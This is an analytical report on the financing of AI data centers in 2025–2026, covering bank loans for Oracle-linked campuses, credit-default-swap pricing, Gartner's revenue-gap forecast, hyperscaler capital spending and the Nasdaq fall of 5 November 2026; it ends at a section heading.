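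In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that lenders had reached their limits on lending to a single company, according to Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge*. Some lenders were avoiding any project with Oracle as the tenant. In May the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan, MUFG and others had spent more than six months trying to sell the $38 billion in loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin. Some banks had offered pieces to non-bank investors at a discount, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026).

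AllMind AI's undated summary, *JPMorgan, MUFG near completion of Oracle's $38 billion data center loan*, put the amount still to be sold at less than $1 billion. A person quoted in Business Insider's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt* said that both campuses were fully financed and that the sale had succeeded overall, but acknowledged that investors had grown wary of Oracle. The developers had their money in any case, but it was uncertain how much of the debt the banks would have to keep.

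Investors were also still willing to lend to Oracle directly. Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) reported that the company received record demand for a $25 billion sale of its own bonds in February 2026, after promising to raise a similar amount in equity. If lenders had broadly expected Oracle to default, that sale would have gone badly too. The slow sales of winter and spring seem to have happened mostly because lenders' loan books were full.

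### Passing on the losses and keeping the loan

Banks that couldn't sell enough of their loans looked for someone to share the losses. In a significant risk transfer, a bank keeps the loans but pays outside investors to absorb part of any loss. Suppose the bank has $10 billion of loans and investors put up $1 billion to cover the first losses, in return for a yearly payment. With total losses of *L* billion dollars, the investors lose

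min(*L*, 1)

and the bank loses whatever is left.

If the $10 billion consists of 500 unrelated loans of $20 million each, and 3% of them default and lose 40% of their value, the total loss is $120 million. The investors cover all of it and keep most of their money. If the $10 billion instead consists of four loans on campuses with the same tenant, and that tenant fails and the loans lose 30% of their value, the total loss is $3 billion. The investors lose the entire $1 billion they put up, and the bank loses the other $2 billion. The same contract is therefore riskier for the investors and protects the bank less when the loans all depend on one tenant.

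Morgan Stanley had looked at such a transfer by December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI’s Borrowing Binge* (2025). In May the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan and SMBC were exploring the idea too. Neither article described a completed deal. Frank Benhamou, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Cheyne Capital, objected to the small number of operators and the construction risk, and said investors would "expect to be paid a bit more". Matthew Moniot of Man Group, another investment firm, said of the loan sizes, "Banks very quickly start choking." Both men's firms could buy this risk and would gain if banks had to pay more to shed it, but their complaint about concentration is correct.

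Banks had a simpler way to hedge against Oracle itself, which was to buy credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company defaults. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that banks with Oracle construction loans were doing so. Trading in the swaps reached about $9.2 billion in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, up from $410 million a year earlier. A bank may buy swaps because it has no room left under its limits, and that demand also pushes up their price. The price is therefore an imperfect measure of Oracle's chance of default, though it is often used as one.

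### Oracle's credit gets worse

In June and July 2026, doubts about repayment became easier to document. Oracle's annual results showed negative free cash flow, $129.5 billion of debt and about $260 billion of data center leases, according to Ranganathan's Reuters report, *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. On 9 July S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. S&P said Oracle's AI business was "increasing its overall credit risk" (quoted in Wisconsin Watch, 2026). Like banks, Wisconsin's utility regulator was asking data center operators for more security, and Oracle had sued it weeks earlier over the new credit requirements.

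S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's yearly capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion. It also called OpenAI a "key credit risk" because OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare data centers for their own businesses much more easily than Oracle could.

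Oracle had little room before the next downgrade. S&P would consider one if Oracle's debt stayed above 4.5 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. S&P's analyst expected the ratio to peak at 4.4. If debt matched the forecast but earnings fell about 2% short, the ratio would reach 4.5. Moody's and Fitch both still rated Oracle one notch higher than S&P did, though Moody's had a negative outlook. Oracle said it was committed to keeping an investment-grade rating.

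A downgrade can also put a bank over its limit for a company even if the bank has made no new loans, because banks usually set lower limits for weaker companies. In the example above, a bank holding $4.5 billion of Oracle-backed debt would exceed its limit if the limit fell from $6 billion to $4 billion.

The price of insuring Oracle's debt rose throughout this period. As a rough guide, if *s* is the yearly price and *R* the share of the debt that lenders expect to recover after a default, the yearly chance of default *p* is

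*p* ≈ *s* / (1 − *R*).

Traders conventionally assume a recovery of 40%, so at the summer peak of 215 basis points, *p* is 2.15% divided by 0.6, or about 3.6% a year and roughly 17% over five years. For Oracle's hyperscaler peers, at around 80 basis points, the five-year figure was about 6%. The other prices in the table come from Cooper of Reuters, GMT8 Press, Dubitsky's *AI Patient Zero* (2026) and BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

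| Date | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle debt | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | $139,000 | 11% |
| March 2026 | $199,000 | 15% |
| Summer 2026, peak reported on 4 August | $215,000 | 17% |
| 12 November 2026 | about $300,000 | 23% |
| 4 December 2026 | $385,000 | 28% |

These percentages probably overstate what traders expected, because sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk and banks' hedging had raised demand. But hedging can't easily explain the whole rise, because Oracle's bonds had also fallen. By early August they yielded 7% to 8%, about what a company rated below investment grade ("junk") would normally pay. On 4 December the price of insurance jumped by 21 basis points after reports that OpenAI had missed a revenue goal. That jump seems to reflect worry about repayment much more than banks' limited capacity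 to hold more debt.

### A Google guarantee that starts when the building is finished

The debt for a campus in Hubbard, Texas, had a much stronger company behind it. Nexus Data Centers was building the campus for Anthropic to rent, and Google was to guarantee Anthropic's rent and power payments in return for about 20% of the project. In late July a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley was lining up $15 billion for the project. Of that, $14 billion was a bridge loan, which is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing, and the rest was a credit line.

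Colliander (2026) reported in *Bankernas AI-larm*, citing the Financial Times, that by early August the banks were planning to replace the debt with bonds as soon as the developer had drawn the loans. That would reduce their AI exposure and make room for new loans. It would also transfer the construction risk to the bondholders, because Google's guarantee was to take effect only once the data center was complete. The bonds were likely to get a junk rating despite the guarantee.

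An analyst cited by Colliander argued that lenders were relying on Google's balance sheet, and that Anthropic's credit mattered only because a default would trigger the guarantee. That is a fair description of the finished campus, but during construction a delay or cost overrun could hurt bondholders even if both companies were financially sound. The project also needed its own gas power plant, which avoided the wait for a grid connection but also had to be built on time.

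Banks planned to sell the loans quickly mostly to free up room for new lending. The expected junk rating, however, reflected a real risk to repayment. Meta covered most of this risk for Hyperion's bondholders by promising to pay full rent even if construction ran late.

Colliander also repeated a Financial Times report that banks had spent months seeking buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on Oracle-linked projects. That is close to the combined original size of the three loans, so it is probably the amount banks had offered for sale, not the amount still unsold in August.

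### Jupiter at 90 cents

In September, banks in the Jupiter group, including Santander and Jefferies, first quoted a price for the New Mexico loan, at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Attempts to sell it more widely had stalled because of worries about Oracle's borrowing and credit, according to 金融界's *硅谷巨头被曝180亿贷款危机，AI泡沫要破了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report. Selling all $18 billion at those prices would have cost the banks between $1.6 billion and $2 billion. Oracle and the two banks did not respond to the report.

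钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压* attributes this price to people who knew what the banks were quoting in private. Such quotes are weaker evidence than a completed sale, and even a small sale would not show what the full $18 billion would sell for. Still, healthy loans of this kind normally trade very close to par, and the banks would have preferred to quote a higher price.

A 10-cent discount is large for a short loan. If Jupiter's loan had the same terms as the Texas and Wisconsin loans, it paid 2.5 percentage points over a benchmark rate and had about three years left. A buyer at 90 cents would then earn about 6.5 points a year over the benchmark, roughly 4 points more than the original lenders. Insurance on Oracle's own debt had cost only 2.15 points at its summer peak, so if the terms were similar, Oracle's chance of default explains at most part of the discount.

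The rest could compensate buyers for a loan that is hard to resell, or for the risk that the project might not finish on time. Jupiter had fierce local opponents, and New Mexico's land office had refused an application for a gas pipeline to the site. Unlike the slow sales of the spring, the September quotes probably reflect some doubt about repayment, though the price alone doesn't show how much was due to that doubt and how much to the banks' need to make room on their books.

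### Pimco buys early and sells half

Pimco benefited from the banks' trouble reselling debt before it became nervous itself. In late 2025, when Bank of America was trying to finance a fourth Oracle campus, in Saline Township, Michigan, Pimco's chief investment officer, Dan Ivascyn, offered to be the main investor if the debt took the form of high-yielding bonds that lasted as long as Oracle's lease. Bank of America first sounded out investors about shorter, cheaper bonds, but lenders were already struggling to resell other Oracle debt. Months later the bank accepted Pimco's terms, according to 金融界's *管理2.3万亿资产的Pimco主导甲骨文160亿AI数据中心融资条款，曾预警该领域私募债务风险* (2026).

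In April 2026, the Oracle data center project in Michigan raised $14 billion by selling bonds due in 2045 that paid 7.5% interest. *Oracle Lands Financing for Michigan Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Pimco bought about $10 billion of them. An announcement by Bank of America (2026) confirms that Pimco's funds were the main lenders but does not give their share. The long bonds spared the project the refinancing that the other Oracle campuses still faced within a few years. The banks had little room for more loans, which had helped Pimco set the price.

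By late October, regulatory filings showed that Pimco had sold about half of these bonds, as it had with its Hyperion bonds. 杨's summary of a Bloomberg report, *AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*, adds that Pimco had bought both below the official issue price and sold while prices were high. It sold about $3 billion of the Hyperion bonds six to eight months after buying them. Half of its original $18 billion is $9 billion, so if both figures are right, it must have sold about $6 billion more at other times.

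The Michigan bonds had meanwhile fallen from 98.7 cents on the dollar at issue to about 88. That price comes from Trace, which records actual bond trades, so it is better evidence than the Jupiter quotes. The fall was similar to Jupiter's discount, but because the bonds last until 2045, it raises a buyer's return by only about 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points a year, depending on how fast the principal is repaid. A similar discount on a three-year loan raises the return by about 4 points a year. Oracle was the tenant in both cases, so buyers seem to have wanted a considerably higher return for Jupiter's particular risks, or for holding a loan that hardly anyone trades.

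Pimco's sales are poor evidence that it expected defaults. It made a profit, remained one of the largest holders of both bonds, and had good reason to reduce two positions that began at a combined $28 billion. Its choice of new deals is better evidence of its views, and shows that it had become choosier about lending to AI but had not stopped. According to unnamed people, it declined the Jupiter loan, about $11 billion of junk bonds from the technology investor SoftBank, and a large debt sale involving Broadcom and Anthropic. But it bought $4 billion of a SpaceX financing that would support that company's AI work.

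### Too much debt at once

Worldwide sales of new AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). Monthly totals are erratic, since a single bond sale the size of Hyperion's would have more than doubled the September figure. But a data center executive told the Financial Times in October that financing a data center had become "much harder".

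On 15 October Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, reported for Semafor that "fear and exasperation" among AI's lenders was growing noticeably. Fear suggests doubts about repayment, but exasperation could simply come from seeing one giant deal after another. Later that month the heads of a large credit fund warned investors in a letter that technology companies might have become "too complacent" about access to "unlimted debt capital". Blakeley (2026), in *The AI boom is running out of credit*, quotes the letter and adds that yields on the safest data center bonds had risen from under 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7%. Bank analysts thought new sales would become much harder as yields approached 8%, and the Michigan bonds, at 88 cents on the dollar, already yielded almost 9%.

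Pimco's comparison of bonds backed by hyperscalers' data center leases with the same companies' other bonds comes closest to separating the two explanations. If investors were worried only about whether Meta or Oracle could pay, both kinds of bond should fall together, leaving the yield gap between them little changed. 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026) reported that by late September the lease-backed bonds paid nearly 180 basis points more. Investors were therefore demanding much more yield for reasons other than the tenant's credit. Those reasons could have been the quantity of these bonds, the difficulty of reselling them, or the construction and renewal risks in the contracts.

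Pimco's strategist Lotfi Karoui emphasized the quantity of bonds and expected the gap to narrow as construction delays reduced the number of new ones. Pimco still owned billions of dollars of these bonds and would gain if the gap narrowed. By 10 November, five days after the fall in technology shares, it had narrowed to about 146 basis points.

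## Whether AI revenue can repay the debt

OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted future revenue, so the lenders behind Oracle's campuses were relying on OpenAI's customers to keep paying it more. In autumn 2026 forecasters disagreed about whether customers across the industry would spend enough. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) projected in October that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030, more than twice what it expected them to get. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), an August case study by the research group Epoch AI, had concluded that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest AI companies.

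These conclusions are compatible. AI can be useful to the people who buy it without being profitable for the companies that sell it, because competition may push its price down to the cost of supplying it. A seller that never makes a profit can still repay its lenders with its shareholders' money, or a guarantor may have to repay them. A lender can also lose money in a thriving industry, for instance by lending too much against a building that opens late.

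### How Gartner reaches a $4.9 trillion gap

Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Including 2025, the total is $7.5 trillion, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Gartner estimates that the owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover this spending and its financing costs and to earn 12% a year on their invested capital. It uses 12% as the hurdle rate, the lowest return that would justify the investment.

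By comparison, Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion in business and consumer AI revenue that it can attribute to AI data centers. Hong puts the difference at $4.9 trillion. Gartner's statement, as carried in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026), gives only the two totals.

The revenue forecast is low partly because Gartner expects companies that sell models and applications but own few data centers to keep much of what customers pay for AI. It predicts that less than half of AI revenue will go to companies with a lot of their own infrastructure. Hong reports an even lower share, with infrastructure owners booking at most 30% of revenue from AI software, services and consumer products against their capital investments. That revenue would reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030". If this were the total for the whole period, 30% would be only $1.3 trillion,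 far below Gartner's $3.6 trillion, so the $4.4 trillion makes more sense as revenue for 2030 alone.

Gartner estimates that if spending continues at this pace, owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of assets by the end of 2030. A company writes down an asset when it recognizes in its accounts that the asset will not earn back its recorded value. Gartner does not expect the 12% return before the end of 2032.

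Other forecasts are hard to compare with this one. *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the industry would need $6 trillion of revenue a year by 2031, whereas Gartner's figure is a total. Forecasts of AI infrastructure spending for 2030 alone range from $1.21 trillion to $3.8 trillion, mostly because the forecasters count different things, according to Software Strategies Blog. Gartner's figure for that year is nearly $2 trillion.

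### Which assumptions matter most

The required return of 12% has a fairly small effect, because capital spending makes up $7.5 trillion of the $8.5 trillion. Financing costs and the return together add only about $1 trillion. If investors required no return, the gap would still be $3.9 trillion.

The cutoff date matters much more. Gartner appears to compare all of owners' spending through 2030 with only the revenue they receive by then. But a chip bought in late 2030 will still have nearly all of its working life ahead of it. Suppose that owners spend $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2027, $1.35 trillion in 2028, $1.65 trillion in 2029 and $1.9 trillion in 2030, which adds up to Gartner's $7.5 trillion. Suppose also that they buy in the middle of each year and that their purchases lose value evenly.

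| What revenue has to cover by the end of 2030 | Cost | Compared with revenue of $3.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| All spending, financing costs and a 12% return (Gartner) | $8.5 trillion | $4.9 trillion short |
| All spending | $7.5 trillion | $3.9 trillion short |
| Only the value used up, if assets last four years | $4.2 trillion | $0.6 trillion short |
| Only the value used up, if assets last six years | $3.0 trillion | $0.6 trillion to spare |

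Most of the gap therefore depends on what the assets will earn after 2030. If customers still want the computing, owners have until the middle of the 2030s to recover the cost of their last purchases, but they will lose that money if newer chips make the old ones worthless by then. There is too little evidence on how long chips stay useful to rule out either case, though the buildings should last much longer.

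The gap also depends on how much of customers' AI spending reaches data center owners. If Gartner's $3.6 trillion is 30% of that spending, a 40% share would bring in $4.8 trillion. That would narrow the gap by $1.2 trillion, more than eliminating the required return and financing costs would.

Gartner probably leaves out some of the benefit as well. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from its social apps, so any gain from using AI to choose which advertisements to show appears as advertising revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier, at an average price 14% higher, according to 杨 (2026) in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. AI did not cause all of that growth, but a forecast that counts Meta's data centers as a cost and none of its advertising revenue as AI revenue would exaggerate the gap.

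Gartner's list of what the revenue has to cover also does not mention electricity, staff or repairs. If it excludes them, owners need more than $8.5 trillion in revenue.

Gartner is most pessimistic about neoclouds. It predicts that more than 80% will stop being independent companies by 2030, because spending on rented AI computing will grow too slowly for most to recover their investment before the current generation of chips is replaced. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that this spending would be $42 billion in 2026 and $66 billion in 2027, and the October statement puts it at $174 billion in 2030. At a steady rate of growth, the total from 2027 to 2030 would be about $460 billion, less than a tenth of what Gartner expects all AI providers to spend on infrastructure over those years. This spending category seems narrow, and if it leaves out large contracts such as Microsoft's with CoreWeave,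 it misses the main customers of the biggest neoclouds. A neocloud that stops being independent also does not necessarily default, since a buyer may take over its debts and pay them.

### What the hyperscalers spent and earned

The capital spending in Gartner's calculation is easier to check than the revenue, because a few public companies account for most of it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives figures for the five hyperscalers. The 2026 figures are mostly forecasts by the companies' managers as of June, and the 2027 figures are Wachter and Wachter's estimates.

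| Capital spending, $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

By the autumn the total for 2026 was out of date. In July Alphabet raised its spending forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion and expected to spend even more in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). In October Meta raised the lower end of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion and kept the upper end at $145 billion. Using the midpoints of both ranges brings the five companies' total to about $780 billion.

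In the third quarter, Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash, 13% less than a year earlier, while its capital spending more than doubled to $51.4 billion. Free cash flow was therefore negative $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Alphabet more than covered the shortfall by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

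The drop in operating cash may be partly temporary. Growing inventories, tax payments, unpaid customer bills and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after contributing $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that outflow, Alphabet would have generated $59.7 billion in operating cash, enough to pay for its capital spending with $8 billion left over. But $59.7 billion would not cover the $63 billion to $73 billion Alphabet had to spend in the next quarter to meet its plan for the year.

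At Meta, capital spending of $34.9 billion exceeded operating cash of $32.8 billion by a much smaller amount. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion and operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion. The fall in income is weak evidence about AI, because operating income would have risen without a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general.

Google Cloud provides the best evidence that selling AI computing can be profitable. Its revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, or 36 cents on each dollar of sales, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But Google Cloud also sells services that have little to do with AI, and most of the new spending hasn't been deducted from its profits yet, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life.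 In one quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation. As depreciation rises over the next few years, Google Cloud will need much higher sales to keep the same margin.

The results Nvidia published in November measure the same spending from the seller's side. The company's revenue in any given quarter would be just as high if its customers never earned that money back.

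Negative free cash flow need not worry holders of Alphabet's own bonds as long as Alphabet can stop building. If it had halved its capital spending in the third quarter, its free cash flow would have been more than $16 billion. But its contracts limit how much it can cut. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031. That is about six years of operating cash flow at the rate of the past 12 months, although the commitments may not all be for AI.

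### What customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI

Revenue at the AI companies has grown very quickly. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February. These figures don't measure profit, and sales may not stay at the same level for a full year.

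The two companies' revenue figures are three months apart, but together they come to at least $72 billion a year. Gartner's forecast of $3.6 trillion from 2025 to 2030 averages $600 billion a year. The two numbers cover different sets of companies, but even this forecast, which leaves owners $4.9 trillion short, depends on enormous growth in AI sales.

Customers would hardly have increased their payments to Anthropic fivefold in five months if they found its products useless. Still, 44% of chief executives struggle to demonstrate a financial return from AI, according to Gartner (2026). The return may be real, in time saved or better work, but a company that can't demonstrate it may find its AI budget easy to cut in a recession. Borrowers with loans of 15 or 20 years will probably have to keep up payments through at least one recession.

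### Epoch AI's case for continued finance

Epoch AI used Anthropic as a case study to test whether a lack of money would stop AI companies from acquiring more computing power. In November 2025, Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue and announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the buildout. Lenders provided about $15.2 billion for data centers and committed $34.5 billion for chips through the company that Apollo and Blackstone set up in June 2026 to lease equipment to Anthropic. Much of this financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue began rising sharply.

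The chip debt has three parts, with different claims on the lease payments and the equipment.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Epoch AI considers the junior notes important because their buyers relied on Anthropic's credit and the chips' resale value, without a guarantee from Broadcom. These buyers received 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Part of that compensates them for being repaid after the A2 lenders, so the guarantee is worth at most 2.75 points to the A2 lenders.

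The data center debt finances five sites with a total capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75% interest even with Google's support, which starts only when each lease begins. Epoch AI suggests that the interest rate reflected the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

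Epoch AI concludes from this record that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for the leading AI companies. It expects lenders to keep accepting suppliers' guarantees, the AI companies' revenue to keep growing, and each loan that performs well to make the next one easier and cheaper. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone say they designed their arrangement to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028.

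The case study is good evidence that lenders were willing to fund a young company's expansion in early 2026, but weaker evidence about whether they would fund the next one. Epoch AI studied a company that succeeded in borrowing, so the study doesn't measure how often others failed. The junior notes were also only 9% of the $50 billion, and Google or Broadcom backed at least part of nearly all the rest. The first chip deal paid for slightly more than 1 gigawatt, and Broadcom's exposure could reportedly reach $29 billion. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of chips would require almost $700 billion of debt and up to $580 billion of guarantees. Lenders would have to believe that Broadcom or another supplier could honor guarantees that large during an AI slump.

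The reluctance that Reuters' sources described in November, even toward loans with a guarantee like Google's, is directly relevant to the first of Epoch AI's expectations, but it does not cancel the loans that Epoch AI counted. Lenders have already committed the money for the chips and are releasing it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. New caution among banks is therefore more likely to affect the expansion from 1 gigawatt to 20 than Anthropic's existing plans.

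The expectation that revenue will grow has held up better. Reports in early December that OpenAI had missed a revenue goal were bad news for Oracle's lenders, but OpenAI's revenue could have missed the goal and still grown fast.

Anthropic's growth has made its chip lease far easier to afford. If the lease payments repay the full $34.5 billion in equal yearly amounts over five years, at an average interest rate of about 6%, they come to roughly $8.2 billion a year. That is about 90% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but 17% of its annualized revenue in May 2026. Anthropic has other contracts, however, including one that Wachter and Wachter mention for 5 gigawatts of computing on Amazon's own AI chips, which is several times as large.

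### What the spending reveals about expectations

Gartner estimates how much revenue planned spending would require and compares that with a separate forecast. Wachter and Wachter instead assume that the spending will break even, and ask how much more productive AI would have to become for that to happen.

In their model, a company keeps adding capital, such as chips and buildings, until the last dollar it invests earns exactly what that dollar costs. In the simplest version, without any chance of further breakthroughs, the best amount of capital *K* is

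*K* = *z* × (*α* / (*r* + *δ*))^(1/(1 − *α*)),

where *z* is productivity, *α* is the share of output that goes to capital, *r* is the return investors require and *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out. If everything in the brackets stays the same, *K* rises in proportion to *z*. A company that wants twice as much capital as before must therefore believe that its productivity has doubled.

The five hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022, and the economists estimate they will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027. To justify that sevenfold increase, productivity in the AI sector has to jump by a factor of about 2.7. Investment rises much more than productivity because, for a while, the companies have to add capital as well as replace what wears out.

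A single jump of this size would add about 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. The model assumes a 50% chance of another jump in each of two years. Further jumps could raise the added growth to 58 points and AI's share of the economy to 39%. The paper contrasts these results with a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who studied which tasks AI could take over and expected it to raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points in ten years.

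This is a useful way to find out what the hyperscalers must expect if they are investing sensibly. It can't show that the expectation is correct, because the model assumes that the investment breaks even. If a company spends $100 million on chips, it might expect to get back $110 million, just enough to cover its cost of capital. Even if it gets back only $70 million, anyone looking at the spending alone would still infer $110 million. The paper calls break-even a conservative assumption because managers normally hope to do better, but it may not be conservative compared with what they actually earn.

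Managers may have other reasons to spend. A company that fears losing its main business to a rival's AI might build data centers at an expected loss because it expects to lose more without them. Whole industries have also been wrong before. Wachter and Wachter note that AI investment in 2026 is a much larger share of the economy than telecommunications investment was at the peak of the late-1990s boom. In 1999, the same reasoning would have implied a large rise in the productivity of telephone and internet networks. Demand for those networks eventually arrived, but too late for many of the companies that had borrowed to build them.

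Another limit for lenders is that the model assumes finance adjusts without friction, so a profitable project can always borrow. But banks had struggled for months to sell Oracle-linked loans, and a project that runs out of money halfway through construction earns nothing, however productive AI becomes.

### Who would bear a shortfall

If AI revenue falls short, a project's owners absorb losses before its lenders do, so lenders' losses depend on how much of each project was financed with debt. The $3.5 trillion of write-downs that Gartner considers possible is about 47% of the $7.5 trillion of spending. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that hyperscalers would pay for about 48% of data center spending with their own cash. That share would absorb a 47% loss if every project had it, but much of the owners' money comes from a few rich companies. At a project like Hyperion, where debt was about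 90% of the asset value, lenders would bear most of a 47% loss unless Meta's guarantee covered it.

Lenders to the hyperscalers have more protection. Wachter and Wachter write that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending, but Gartner thinks their other businesses could support their AI investments for years. Gartner's view is more convincing for Alphabet, which had $40.6 billion of operating income in the third quarter. Wachter and Wachter's warning fits Oracle much better, which has negative free cash flow and a credit rating one step above junk.

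The result can differ even between lenders to the same borrower. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying for its chips while the leasing company still owed $30 billion to its senior lenders and $4.5 billion to its junior ones. If the chips sold for $32 billion, the senior lenders would be repaid in full and the junior lenders would get the remaining $2 billion. If the chips sold for only $10 billion, the senior lenders would get all of it, Broadcom would owe them the other $20 billion, and the junior lenders would lose everything. The chips would have been a bad investment, but the senior lenders would lose nothing as long as Broadcom could pay.

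## The market fall of 5 November 2026

On 5 November 2026 shareholders sharply lowered their valuations of AI companies. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers every company listed on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.5% in its worst day since April 2025.

### Two days after the vote

In the midterm elections on Tuesday, 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress and the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Nevada, Georgia and Michigan, according to 金融界's *民主党拿下参众两院多数引发AI数据中心监管担忧，纳指跌5.52%* (2026).

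Most shares rose the next day. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, gained 3%, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years. The S&P 500, which covers about 500 large companies, gained 1.6%. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) links the rally to a fall of more than 8% in the oil price and to hopes that a divided government would mean steadier policy.

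Companies that supply data centers were already falling during this rally. Vistra, which generates electricity, lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13%. Nvidia fell 3%. But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose because some investors thought limits on construction would leave the hyperscalers with more cash, according to *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN report on KSL.

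On Thursday the selling spread to the hyperscalers and most other companies.

| Index or company | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Dow | 3.4% |
| S&P 500 | 4.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 5.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (the largest nonfinancial companies on Nasdaq) | 6.4% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | 12.3% |
| AMD (chips) | 17% |
| Nebius (neocloud) | 15% |
| CoreWeave (neocloud) | 10% |
| Nvidia (chips) | 9.3% |
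| Oracle | more than 7% |
| Meta | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 3.6% |
| Alphabet, Amazon | 2.2% each |

Shares in companies that earn their money from the construction boom, or depend on borrowing to take part in it, fell much more than shares in the richest companies paying for it. Among the five hyperscalers, Oracle had the weakest finances and the largest fall.

The wider market's moves over the two days nearly offset each other. The Dow closed on Thursday about 0.5% below its election-day close, while the Nasdaq Composite fell about 4% over the same period.

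### $2.3, $2.5 or $3 trillion

Published estimates of the loss differ partly because they cover different companies, but estimates for the Nasdaq 100 alone also differ. Ehsan (2026), in *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020*, and 金融界 both give $2.3 trillion, while the Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report, gives $2.5 trillion. With a fall of 6.36%, these figures imply that the companies in the index were worth about $36 trillion and $39 trillion, respectively, the day before. One possible reason for the gap is that the estimates treat shares that rarely trade, such as founders' holdings, differently.

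KSL instead reports the $2.5 trillion as the Nasdaq Composite's loss. The Composite includes all the Nasdaq 100 companies and thousands of smaller ones, so its total loss was probably somewhat larger than the Nasdaq 100's.

The $3 trillion loss in Gioino's article covers all American shares, but only up to Thursday afternoon, when the S&P 500 was down about 3.8%. If the whole market's losses then grew in proportion to the index's fall, they reached about $3.5 trillion by the close.

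None of these figures measures cash that a company lost. *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100* (Sunny K S, 2026) gives the example of a company with a billion shares. If each share falls by $10, the company's market value falls by $10 billion, but its bank balance stays the same. CoreWeave's existing customers also owed it the same payments on Thursday evening as they had that morning.

### Feared and actual limits on construction

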